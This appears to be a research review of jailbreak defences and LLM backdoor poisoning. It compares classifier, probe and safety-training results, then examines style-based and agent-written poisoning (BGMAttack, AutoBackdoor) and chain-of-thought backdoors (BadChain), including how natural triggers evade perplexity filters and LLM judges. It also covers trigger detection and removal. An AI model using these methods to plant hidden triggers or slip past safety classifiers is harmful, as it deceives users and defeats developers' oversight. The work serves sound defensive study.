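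| Attack | No defence (%) | Goal prioritisation (%) | Llama Guard 3 (%) | SmoothLLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded requests | 63 | 1 | 35 | 2 |
| GPTFuzzer | 64 | 28 | 19 | 48 |
| ReNeLLM | 75 | 38 | 29 | 53 |

Goal prioritisation and SmoothLLM stopped almost all the encoded requests, but many prompts from the two attacks that use a language model to reword prompts still succeeded. Llama Guard did best against those two attacks and worst against encoded text, whose meaning it may not detect. Goal prioritisation adds almost no computation and Llama Guard adds one model call, while the computation SmoothLLM needs grows with the number of prompt copies it uses.

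### Classifiers that judge content

A classifier can block many attack prompts without preventing many successful attacks. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which studies filters that work on encrypted text, Llama Guard blocked about 61% of attack prompts on average but lowered the average attack success rate by only about a third, from 11.0% to 7.1%. JBShield blocked 23% of the prompts but left the success rate unchanged for all six kinds of attack, so the prompts it blocked would apparently have failed anyway.

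False positive rates also vary between classifiers. On one set of harmless prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) measured 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for Prompt Guard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation filter. Its own system, which compares each prompt with known attacks, had a rate of 1.6%. The system detected every prompt based on the AIM and developer-mode templates, as expected of a method that looks for similar text.

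A fast first check followed by a more careful one can reduce both false positives and delay. *TrajGuard* (2026) monitors the target model's hidden states as it generates a reply and sends suspicious cases to a language model to judge. On Vicuna-7B, the hidden-state monitor alone added 0.8 milliseconds per reply but flagged 18.4% of harmless prompts. The language model alone, which checked the reply every 40 tokens, flagged 1.0% and added 750 milliseconds. Together they also flagged 1.0% but added 190 milliseconds.

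### Anthropic's classifiers and the effort needed to get past them

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the model's output as it is written and can stop the answer partway. Language models wrote much of the classifiers' training data from a list of permitted and forbidden topics, and one of them also generated new jailbreaks for that training.

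A version designed to block requests about chemical weapons raised the refusal rate from 14% to over 95% on jailbreak attempts kept out of training. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. People competing for prizes of up to $15,000 spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype, and no one got it to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. However, the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version.

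In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a two-classifier system, like that of Sharma and colleagues, and three successors. The first successor uses one classifier that judges the answer together with the prompt. The second adds a first stage, a classifier that uses less compute and passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the third, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the target model's hidden states. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and a weighted average of their scores decides the outcome.

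In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused (%) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038 | 150 |
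| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The drop in compute is clear, but the evidence that the last system is more robust than the others is weaker. If high-risk jailbreaks occurred independently at the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 on average, and the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%. The new design also explains less of the drop in refusals than it seems to. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported by Sharma and colleagues, but they also built a version of the older system, and it refused only 0.073%. Scientists may also be affected more than the average over all traffic suggests, since the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

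In 1,736 hours of testing, red-teamers found only one high-risk jailbreak of the last system. It took 30 hours to find and did not answer all eight questions at the required level. Nobody in the prize programme found a jailbreak that met that standard for the two-stage system either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme eventually found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether red-teaming finds a jailbreak therefore depends on who is looking and for how long.

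Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks of the kind that had worked against the older system. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The relative drop in accuracy, called the jailbreak tax, was 56% for the first and 34% for the second.

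All these results come from the developer and cover only weapons. The last system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. The counts don't separate human-written prompts from model-written ones, so they don't give a success rate for generated attacks.

### Safety training and known patterns

Safety training adds little or no computation to each reply, but developers have to repeat it for every model. Xu and colleagues tested its effects by fine-tuning two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench, the set of harmful requests used in their main experiments. GPTFuzzer's success rate fell from 87.5% to 6% on Qwen and from 74.5% to 0% on Mistral. On harmful requests outside HarmBench, it fell to 0% on Qwen and 10% on Mistral.

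Attacks that write a new prompt for each request remained much more effective. PAIR still succeeded on 50% of the HarmBench requests to Qwen, compared with 51% before, and on 44% of those to Mistral. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 64% for both models, which was an increase for Qwen. Small differences may be noise, because the paper gives PAIR's original rate on Mistral as 96% in this experiment and 79.5% in the main one, but the difference from GPTFuzzer is too large to dismiss as noise. The fine-tuned models may have learned to refuse a family of templates without learning to recognise a harmful purpose in new wording.

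An attacker model can also train against the improved target, and AdvPrompter regained part of its success this way. Training a model to refuse more often can make it refuse harmless requests too, as Llama 2 does, but Xu and colleagues did not measure this in their fine-tuned models.

### Do different jailbreaks use different weaknesses?

If all jailbreaks changed a model's internal state in the same way, a defence trained on some of them would detect the rest. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods on five small open models. They trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each prompt to predict whether the attack would succeed.

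When the same attack methods appeared in training and testing, the probes were at least 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Accuracy on the omitted method was often below the 50% expected from guessing, and the average was typically under 70%. Mistral's Ministral-8B was the only model with consistently better results.

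Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different features of the prompt. Alternatively, the probes may have partly learned to identify the attack method. Some methods succeed much more often than others, so recognising the method would help to predict success, but not when the method was unfamiliar. That can't be the whole explanation, because adjusting the hidden states according to the probes changed how often the models complied. The probes had therefore detected features that affect behaviour, even if these features weren't common to all jailbreaks.

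This result gives reason to doubt that Hidden State Guard's near-perfect scores would extend to new kinds of attack. It matters less for Anthropic's probe, which also monitors the answer, because a harmful answer can look much the same whatever attack produced it. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on attempts by people whose work was absent from the training data, but those people may have used methods that the data already covered. Kirch and colleagues' test is stricter in that respect.

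### Conversations and accounts

A filter that checks each message separately can miss a request that develops over several turns. ActorAttack, also called ActorBreaker, builds up its requests like this. In *HE-Guardrail*, three guardrails let through between 98.5% and 99.8% of its conversations, and Llama Guard lowered its attack success rate only from 16.3% to 16.2%.

Account monitoring checks for repeated attempts across conversations. In principle, it works well against attacks such as PAIR, which may send 90 prompts for one request. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of PAIR's prompts and 0.1% of harmless ones, and flags are independent. Investigating every account with two or more flags in 90 prompts would catch about 94% of full PAIR runs and 0.4% of harmless users. If PAIR succeeded after 24 prompts, roughly its average on GPT-4, it would have been caught by then only about 34% of the time.

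These figures are only an illustration. Xu and colleagues' five types of defence do not include account monitoring. The red-teamers in Cunningham and colleagues' last test made about 114 attempts per hour. A provider might soon suspend an ordinary account that did this, so such tests could underestimate how well a deployed service is protected. Monitoring is least useful when the attacker has already found a working prompt, whether through a template search or on another model.

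### Transfer to another model

A prompt developed on one model exploits the gaps in that model's safety training, and another model may have different gaps. Xu and colleagues developed prompts on four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and tried them on three open models. Persuasive prompts succeeded 36% of the time, AutoDAN-Turbo's 30% and PAIR's 28%, but GPTFuzzer's only 8%.

The paper also reports a transfer ratio, the success rate on the new model divided by the rate on the original. PAIR's average ratio was 1.34, so its prompts tended to do better on the new models, probably because some of the original models were harder to jailbreak. An attack can have a high ratio and still usually fail. DrAttack had the highest ratio, 2.62, but its prompts succeeded only 11% of the time.

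Generated prompts can be unreliable even when the model stays the same. Xu and colleagues used each attack to generate ten prompts for each of 12 questions. PAIR's prompts worked only some of the time on nine of the questions, and ReNeLLM's did on all 12. The paper measures stability by the standard deviation of the outcomes, which is zero whether all ten prompts work or all ten fail, so an attack that always fails also counts as stable.

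### New versions of a model

An update can suddenly stop a fixed prompt from working, as happened with the forum prompts in *JailbreakRadar*, but a newer model isn't always safer. Wei, Shang and Bai found that GPTFuzzer succeeded 16% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 89% on Llama-3.1-8B, while ReNeLLM's success rate rose from 52% to 77%. The rate for encoded requests fell from 77% to 57%, which contradicts the paper's statement that Llama 2 was safer against every attack. Across three versions of Mistral-7B, GPTFuzzer's success rate rose from 88% to 97%. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo, ReNeLLM's rate fell from 95% to 52%, but GPTFuzzer's rose from 39% to 44%.

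Xu and colleagues found large differences between models of similar age. The average success rate across 13 attacks was 17% on o1-mini and 23% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 62% on both DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. Older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral-7B were around 60%. The developer's safety work therefore seems to matter more than the release date.

Low averages can also depend on the choice of requests. When Xu and colleagues replaced HarmBench's requests with new ones, PAIR's success rate rose from 14% to 32% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 16.5% to 36% on o1-mini. The new requests may have been easier, or the models may have been better prepared for HarmBench because it is well known.

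Even the most resistant models were vulnerable to particular methods. GPTFuzzer succeeded on only 1% of HarmBench requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but ReNeLLM succeeded on 79.5%. GPT-5.1 showed a similar spread in Fang and colleagues' tests. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the highest success rate is a better measure of the risk from a determined attacker than the average.

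## Backdoor triggers and poisoned data written by language models

A backdoor trigger may have to survive for months while other people inspect the training data, fine-tune the model and scan it for tampering, whereas a jailbreak prompt only has to work on the day of the attack. Attackers therefore have a reason to make triggers and poisoned samples look like ordinary text, which language models write well. But a trigger that resembles ordinary text can also be harder for the model to learn, easier for it to forget and more likely to appear by accident.

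### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

The attacker chooses a trigger and a behaviour, then adds or alters training examples so that the two occur together. Someone then trains a model on a mix of these examples and clean ones, often without knowing that some are poisoned. The model learns to associate the trigger with the behaviour while also learning its normal task.

Hand-crafted triggers are often rare words or fixed sentences. Rare words hardly ever occur in clean text, which makes them easy for a model to learn but also easy to notice. A language model can instead rewrite whole texts so that its own style becomes the trigger, or propose a natural phrase and write the poisoned samples that contain it. Language models also propose trigger phrases for BadChain, an attack on the chain of thought.

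### Rewriting style as the trigger

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested the first approach, which they called BGMAttack, in *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*. They had ChatGPT paraphrase reviews and news articles, then gave the paraphrases the label the attacker wanted. A classifier trained on this data learns to associate ChatGPT's typical word choices with that label. To use the backdoor, the attacker has ChatGPT rewrite a text before submitting it.

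The main target was BERT, a small language model released several years before ChatGPT, so the results are historical. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent before and after three further rounds of fine-tuning on clean data. The comparison attacks insert rare words, insert one fixed sentence, or translate the text into Chinese and back.

| Dataset (average tokens) | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Back-translation | ChatGPT |
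|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, short reviews (19) | 100 → 100 | 100 → 99.8 | 83.8 → 46.8 | 90.2 → 56.1 |
| AG News (38) | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 95.4 → 56.7 | 98.2 → 84.7 |
| Amazon reviews (79) | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 98.1 → 73.8 | 99.4 → 92.8 |
| Yelp reviews (136) | 99.9 → 99.9 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 98.6 → 79.6 | 99.5 → 96.5 |
| IMDB reviews (231) | 100 → 100 | 99.4 → 99.4 | 98.7 → 78.3 | 99.5 → 88.0 |

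BGMAttack's average attack success rate fell from 97.35% to about 84% after fine-tuning on clean data. The largest drop was on SST-2, from 90.24% to 56.14%, while the rare-word trigger stayed at 100%. A rare word probably survives because clean data never contains it, so further training doesn't contradict what the model has learned. Human writing shares many features with ChatGPT's, and clean examples with those features have correct labels, which would weaken the link between ChatGPT's style and the attacker's label. SST-2's texts are also short, so they give the classifier less evidence of style.

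Even the 56% may overstate the backdoor's effect. ASR here counts every rewritten text that gets the attacker's label, and a paraphrase can change a text's meaning. On SST-2, the paraphrases scored only 0.65 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.80 or more on the other datasets, so some reviews may have received the wrong label because ChatGPT blurred the opinion in them.

The backdoor lowered clean accuracy by 1.81 percentage points on average, but by more than five points on SST-2. Li, Yang and colleagues poisoned about 15% of each dataset in these tests. On AG News, poisoning 3% was enough for an attack success rate of 91%, but that is still about 3,300 articles.

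The rewritten texts had an average perplexity of 37.64, compared with about 142 for back-translation and 148 for an older attack that paraphrases text into an unusual sentence structure. By this measure they were also more fluent than the original human texts, which averaged about 92. A filter for improbable wording would therefore miss them. Filtering for unusually probable wording might catch them, but it would also flag people who use a chatbot to improve their writing. The evidence on stealth comes mostly from automatic measures like this one, and Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that independent human evaluation is still needed.

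This kind of trigger also depends on a product that the attacker doesn't control. If OpenAI changes ChatGPT's style, a classifier trained on the old style may no longer respond to new paraphrases. An attacker can avoid this by running a model locally. BART, an older open model, averaged 96.89% with its summaries as the trigger, but the paper's example of its output consists of repetitive fragments that a reader would find odd.

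### An agent that writes the poisoned data

*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) automated the second approach. An agent proposes a phrase that suits the topic, writes questions and answers around it, and checks whether they read naturally. It revises or discards poor samples, then starts the fine-tuning. An attack with 100 poisoned samples took about 21 minutes on one data-centre GPU and cost about two cents in fees for the language model that wrote the data.

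In one test, the researchers trained models to recommend McDonald's whenever a question contained the words "fast food". In another, they trained models to claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company. They mixed 10 to 200 poisoned samples with 1,000 clean ones and compared the agent's data with four existing attacks. Two of these insert a fixed word, one at the start of the prompt and the other at a random position. The third, virtual prompt injection, makes the model act as if a hidden instruction were present, and the fourth uses several triggers. The table gives the ASR in per cent with 100 poisoned samples.

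| Attack | Recommendation: Llama 3.1 | Recommendation: Mistral | Recommendation: Qwen2.5 | False claim: Llama 3.1 | False claim: Mistral | False claim: Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prefix | 98.3 | 98.5 | 92.3 | 100 | 100 | 88.2 |
| Fixed word, random position | 76.7 | 90.4 | 84.2 | 97.1 | 96.1 | 52.9 |
| Virtual prompt injection | 94.0 | 96.2 | 76.2 | 100 | 100 | 46.9 |
| Several triggers | 86.1 | 86.4 | 84.6 | 98.6 | 96.1 | 48.7 |
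| AutoBackdoor | 89.0 | 92.8 | 82.5 | 95.3 | 100 | 43.7 |

The fixed prefix did best or tied for best in every column. On the recommendation task with Llama 3.1, it succeeded 98.28% of the time and AutoBackdoor 88.95%. Averaged over all six columns, the prefix's success rate was about 96%, AutoBackdoor's was 84%, and the other three were between 83% and 86%. The agent's data was therefore about as effective as most of the older attacks.

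Some of the paper's claims don't match its results. It says that AutoBackdoor outperformed virtual prompt injection and the attack with several triggers on Qwen2.5's false-claim task, but AutoBackdoor's 43.73% was the lowest of the five attacks. There were only about 50 test prompts, so its last place may be due to chance, but its 44-point gap behind the fixed prefix is too large to be explained that way. The paper also claims over 90% success with 200 samples, which holds for five of the six combinations of model and task, but Qwen2.5 reached only 63.14% on the false-claim task.

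The recommendation task may also overstate every attack's success. An answer counts as a success if it mentions McDonald's in a meaningful way, and a model without a backdoor would often do that when asked about fast food. The false claim is a better test because a model without a backdoor would almost never make it.

AutoBackdoor's main advantage was that it was harder to detect. A GPT-4 judge flagged nearly 100% of the prompts with a fixed trigger word, 40% to 70% of those from the other two attacks, and 5% to 8% of AutoBackdoor's. That last figure might be no higher than the judge's false alarm rate on clean prompts, in which case the judge would be useless against AutoBackdoor.

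However, the judge assessed prompts one at a time, and poisoned samples can look more suspicious as a group. AutoBackdoor uses the same phrase in every poisoned question and names the same target in every answer. A defender who counted which phrases and names occur together might notice 100 answers about McDonald's among 1,100, even if each one looks normal. The pattern would be harder to spot in a large dataset where many harmless phrases also occur together.

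The attack also worked on closed models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, although the researchers had to upload the data by hand. On the recommendation task, GPT-4o-mini reached 47.05% with 10 poisoned samples and 97.96% with 100.

The hardest task was to make a model recommend acceptance of any research paper that contained the trigger. Even when half the training data was poisoned, the highest ASR was 56%, and that required a model that had already learned to write reviews. With 10% poisoned data, it was 8%. Li, Li and colleagues suspect that a short phrase has less influence in an input as long as a research paper. A trigger that works well in a one-line question may therefore work poorly in a long document.

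### When the trigger appears by accident

If a backdoor's trigger is an ordinary phrase, users can activate it by accident. Suppose the phrase occurs in one of every 10,000 messages to a service that receives a million messages a day. Users would activate the backdoor about 100 times a day and might soon report the strange answers. They would almost never type a random string of characters by accident, so a trigger of that kind would rarely be activated this way.

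Whether accidental activation is a fault depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants to advertise a restaurant would be happy for every question about fast food to activate the backdoor, but one who wants secret control over a model would not. Triggers based on style or circumstances can occur even more often in normal use than trigger phrases. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) includes triggers such as a user's location, a request in French and a formal tone. BGMAttack's backdoor could be activated by any review that someone had improved with ChatGPT. BGMAttack's clean accuracy doesn't measure this because it is calculated on the original texts.

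Inputs that only resemble the trigger can also activate a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger. In one very small model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, three or more tokens often activated it, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also cause harmful responses.

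Other backdoors are more precise. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested triggers similar but not identical to the planted one, and the models usually behaved normally. In their fine-tuning experiments, the training data also included refusals to harmful requests that lacked the trigger, which probably helped the model learn the difference.

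*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) reports that contrasting examples are crucial for preventing false activation but may limit the attack success rate. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that require several triggers at once, which sharply reduces accidental activation, but the attack fails if any one of them is missing.

### How many poisoned samples a backdoor needs

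How much an attacker gains by having a language model write poisoned samples depends partly on how many samples the attack needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and tried to make each model produce gibberish after a fixed trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

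The same pattern appeared when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. For a given number of poisoned samples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate. Giving the poisoning rate as a percentage can therefore be misleading, because the same number of poisoned samples is a much smaller share of a large dataset.

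*Composite Backdoor Attacks* had found that larger models needed more poisoned data. To match a 7-billion-parameter model, the 13-billion-parameter model needed at least 5% poisoned samples and the 30-billion-parameter model at least 10%. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the older paper fine-tuned existing models with a trigger in several parts, which may be harder to learn than a single fixed string.

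The benefit of extra poisoned samples usually levels off. In *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a fixed-word trigger that removes refusals had a success rate of 82.71% with 100 samples and 87.88% with 400, with little improvement after 200. The success rate of AutoBackdoor's false-claim attack on Llama 3.1 rose from 25% with ten samples to 90% with 50 and 98% with 200. On Qwen2.5, the rate was still rising at 200, so no single number of samples works for every model and task.

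It is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for a natural trigger, since Souly, Rando and colleagues used fixed triggers. BGMAttack used 3,300 articles, which suggests that a style may require far more, but BERT is a different kind of model and 3% was not necessarily the minimum. If a few hundred samples are enough, a person could write them in a few days. A language model would then mainly help by making the wording natural and varied, or by preparing many different attacks, rather than by producing more text for one attack.

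### Finding the trigger

Perplexity filters work well against rare words but poorly against natural triggers. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared ONION, which deletes words that make a sentence less probable, with their own method, in which a language model tries to reconstruct the trigger. The table gives the ASR in per cent for BERT classifiers, averaged over three datasets.

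| Trigger | No defence | ONION | BadLLM-TG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 92.8 | 11.6 | 14.5 |
| Fixed sentence | 99.7 | 87.5 | 4.9 |
| Biblical style | 85.1 | 81.5 | 18.7 |
| Sentence structure | 95.5 | 93.8 | 19.0 |

The fixed sentence shows that a person can write a trigger that gets past a perplexity filter without using a language model, since ONION leaves an ordinary sentence largely intact. But the same sentence appears in thousands of training examples, so it is easy to find by counting repeated sentences.

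BadLLM-TG uses a language model to generate triggers, as an attacker might, but for defence. It first identifies the label the attacker probably wants from changes in the classifier's confidence early in training. Llama-3.3-70B then generates a possible trigger based on examples with that label and adds it to clean examples. If the classifier doesn't switch to the attacker's label, the model revises the trigger. Finally, the defender retrains the classifier on correctly labelled examples that contain the reconstructed trigger.

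Feedback from the classifier mattered most for triggers without an obvious marker. When Zhang and colleagues removed this feedback in a test on one dataset, the attack success rate rose by about 8 points for rare-word triggers but by 71 for triggers based on sentence structure. The language model could apparently detect an odd word from the examples alone but needed trial and error to find a grammatical pattern.

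The full method lowered the average ASR from 93.3% to 14.3%, but clean accuracy also fell from 91.9% to 88.6%, and in the worst case from 91% to 70%. The defender also needs the poisoned dataset. In the main test, 20% of that dataset was poisoned, and a dataset with only 250 poisoned documents among millions would give the language model much less evidence of the poisoning.

Someone who downloads a model usually has no access to its training data. Malware scanners can look for malicious code in the files, but a backdoor of this kind is part of the weights, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft therefore try to recover the poisoned data from the model itself. They prompt it with only the marker that normally opens a user's message and let it generate text under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often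 reproduce memorized poisoned samples, including the trigger.

The scanner looks for strings that recur in this output and tests them as possible triggers. When a string is a real trigger, the model tends to process it largely separately from the rest of the prompt, and the model's output tends to become more predictable and to differ from what it would otherwise write. An incomplete version of the trigger often activates the backdoor too, which causes accidental activations but also makes the backdoor easier to find, because the scanner doesn't need the exact trigger.

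According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a backdoor scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with a backdoor that produces insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since zero false alarms among them is consistent with a true rate of up to about 20%.

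The scanner might work on AutoBackdoor's triggers, because every poisoned sample contains the same phrase. A trigger based on style or meaning would be harder to detect, since it may have no recurring string. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods, which assumed that the defender already knew the harmful behaviour, worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

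A defender may still be able to learn roughly what a trigger involves. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that searches for prompts related to a hidden behaviour. For a jailbreak backdoor triggered by lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, but none of the prompts it found activated the backdoor. Such a result could help an investigator narrow the search but would not prove that a backdoor exists.

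*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to identify its own trigger. Another option is to detect the behaviour instead of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple classifiers of a model's internal activity almost perfectly separated cases where it was about to misbehave from normal ones, without information about the trigger. Those models had backdoors planted deliberately for controlled tests, so the result may not apply to subtler behaviour such as a biased recommendation.

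### Removing the backdoor

Clean fine-tuning is the simplest way to remove a backdoor, but its results vary widely. In the BGMAttack tests, rare-word triggers in BERT remained almost fully effective after it. In the AutoBackdoor tests, it lowered the fixed prefix's attack success rate on the recommendation task from 98.7% to 78.7% for Llama 3.1. The peer-review backdoor's success rate fell from 56% to 0%.

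Li, Li and colleagues also tried three defences. Pruning deletes some of the model's weights, CleanGen corrects the output during generation, and CROW trains the model's layers to behave more consistently. The table gives the percentage ASR remaining on Llama 3.1 after each defence, with 200 poisoned samples. The ranges cover the four comparison attacks.

| Defence | Recommendation: AutoBackdoor | Recommendation: other attacks | False claim: AutoBackdoor | False claim: other attacks |
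|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 73.5 | 70.5–78.7 | 68.8 | 74.1–79.0 |
| Pruning | 71.4 | 65.7–74.8 | 78.5 | 73.1–89.2 |
| CleanGen | 75.5 | 67.4–73.5 | 90.2 | 70.6–96.1 |
| CROW | 89.8 | 72.3–85.6 | 93.1 | 64.3–84.3 |

The paper concludes that backdoors written by agents are harder to remove. This is true for CROW on both tasks, but on the false-claim task, AutoBackdoor had the lowest remaining ASR of the five attacks after clean fine-tuning. In most other cases, its ASR was within the range of the hand-crafted attacks. More importantly, none of the defences lowered any attack's ASR below 64%.

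An attack success rate measured straight after training may not predict how long a backdoor will last. Souly, Rando and colleagues planted several backdoors that made a model switch from English to German, all with nearly perfect success. Further pre-training on clean data slowly weakened them, at rates that depended on how the poisoned samples had been distributed. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive the full safety training of a commercial model. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning resisted standard safety training.

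More specialised methods attack the association itself. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, start with the case in which the defender knows the trigger. They add it to ordinary prompts and train the model to give its normal answers anyway, by minimising

$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid \bar{x}_i)$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is a prompt with the trigger and $y_i$ the correct answer without the malicious part. This replaces the unwanted response while preserving the model's ability to answer the question.

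If the trigger is unknown, defenders first create a substitute. They hold the model's weights fixed and adjust a set of artificial input tokens until the tokens produce the malicious response, then train the model to ignore them. The substitute doesn't have to resemble the real trigger as text, so this approach could in principle work for natural phrases. But the paper's experiments used a fixed phrase as the trigger and a fixed insult as the response.

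A substitute trigger may not use the same internal mechanism as the real one. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch language after a trigger and found that the internal features that detect the trigger don't necessarily control the response. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch. A repair that only keeps the model from detecting one version of a trigger could therefore leave another version still able to cause the behaviour.

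*Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites a method that trains a model to resist disturbances in its internal activity, which improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown. *Simulate and Eliminate* requires the defender to have seen at least part of the malicious response. An unexpected insult is easy to recognise as malicious, but a recommendation for a popular restaurant could pass as an honest answer.

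## Triggers that act through the chain of thought

Some backdoors corrupt the chain of thought, so that a wrong answer appears to follow from the model's own reasoning, whereas BGMAttack and AutoBackdoor link a trigger directly to an output. In BadChain, the trigger is in the question and makes the model insert a false step before it answers. In DarkMind, the trigger appears in the reasoning itself, for example when the model adds numbers, so the question can be ordinary.

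### An extra step learned from examples

Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *BadChain*, planted a backdoor through the prompt alone. They altered demonstrations that include a chain of thought. One standard demonstration asks how many trees workers planted if a grove went from 15 trees to 21. The reasoning subtracts 15 from 21 and the answer is 6. To poison it, an attacker would put the trigger after the question, keep the subtraction, add a step that multiplies the result by 2.1, and give the answer as 12.6. In general, the change is

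$$[q,\;x_1,\dots,x_M,\;a]\;\longrightarrow\;[q+t,\;x_1,\dots,x_M,\;x^{*},\;\tilde{a}]$$

where $q$ is the question, $x_1$ to $x_M$ are the correct steps, $a$ is the correct answer, $t$ is the trigger, $x^{*}$ is the planted step and $\tilde{a}$ is the wrong answer. When a new question contains the trigger, the model usually solves it as normal and then multiplies by 2.1. In the paper's illustration, this turns an economic forecast of 20.8284 into about 43.74.

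The planted step differs between tasks. In multiple-choice questions it moves the answer one letter along, and in true-or-false questions it reverses the answer.

The attacker must control the demonstrations and add the trigger to the user's question. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a dishonest prompt-writing service or someone who intercepts prompts on their way to the model could do this. Such an attacker could also instruct the model to give a wrong answer. The backdoor's advantage is that the prompt contains no openly malicious instruction.

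Xiang and colleagues report two success rates. The ASR is the share of triggered questions on which the model follows the planted step. The target-answer rate is the share on which it reaches the exact wrong answer that the attacker intended. A model that makes a mistake before the multiplication can follow the planted step and still miss the intended answer. If such mistakes are as common with the trigger as without it,

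$$\text{target-answer rate}\approx\text{ASR}\times\text{clean accuracy}$$

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.7% with one of the triggers and an accuracy of 91.2% without any attack. The product of these two rates, 90.9%, is close to the measured target-answer rate of 90.3%. On the harder MATH problems, the product is about 68%, but the measured rate was 47.7%. GPT-4 may have got the extra multiplication wrong on these problems, or the trigger may have disturbed the earlier steps.

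The planted step is essential to the attack. An earlier method that changes the question and answer in the demonstrations but adds no false step never had an ASR above 18.3%. It produced the intended answer on up to 42.4% of true-or-false questions, but any wrong answer to such a question is the one the attacker wants. When asked to explain BadChain's trigger, GPT-4 usually described an extra operation on the result. Its explanations of the earlier method's demonstrations gave the trigger no significant role. Models don't always explain their own behaviour correctly, but these explanations are consistent with the success rates.

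### A hand-picked symbol and a generated phrase

The researchers chose one trigger themselves, a short string of characters that resembles a face. A spelling checker might remove it, so they also used language models to generate phrases of a few rare words that wouldn't change the answers to the questions. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 each generated the phrases for attacks on themselves, and GPT-3.5 generated those for both GPT models.

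The table gives the ASR in per cent under standard chain-of-thought prompting, with the symbol first and the phrase second. GSM8K, MATH and ASDiv contain mathematics problems, CSQA contains multiple-choice common-sense questions, StrategyQA contains true-or-false questions, and the Letter task is to join the last letters of several words. All four targets are from 2023.

| Target | GSM8K | MATH | ASDiv | CSQA | StrategyQA | Letter | Average |
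|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 65.7 / 83.2 | 82.4 / 89.1 | 83.7 / 96.7 | 66.4 / 92.6 | 92.6 / 87.8 | 40.0 / 36.0 | 71.8 / 80.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.2 / 77.8 | 57.8 / 72.9 | 84.6 / 85.9 | 78.3 / 79.2 | 94.3 / 93.6 | 89.9 / 89.4 | 80.7 / 83.1 |
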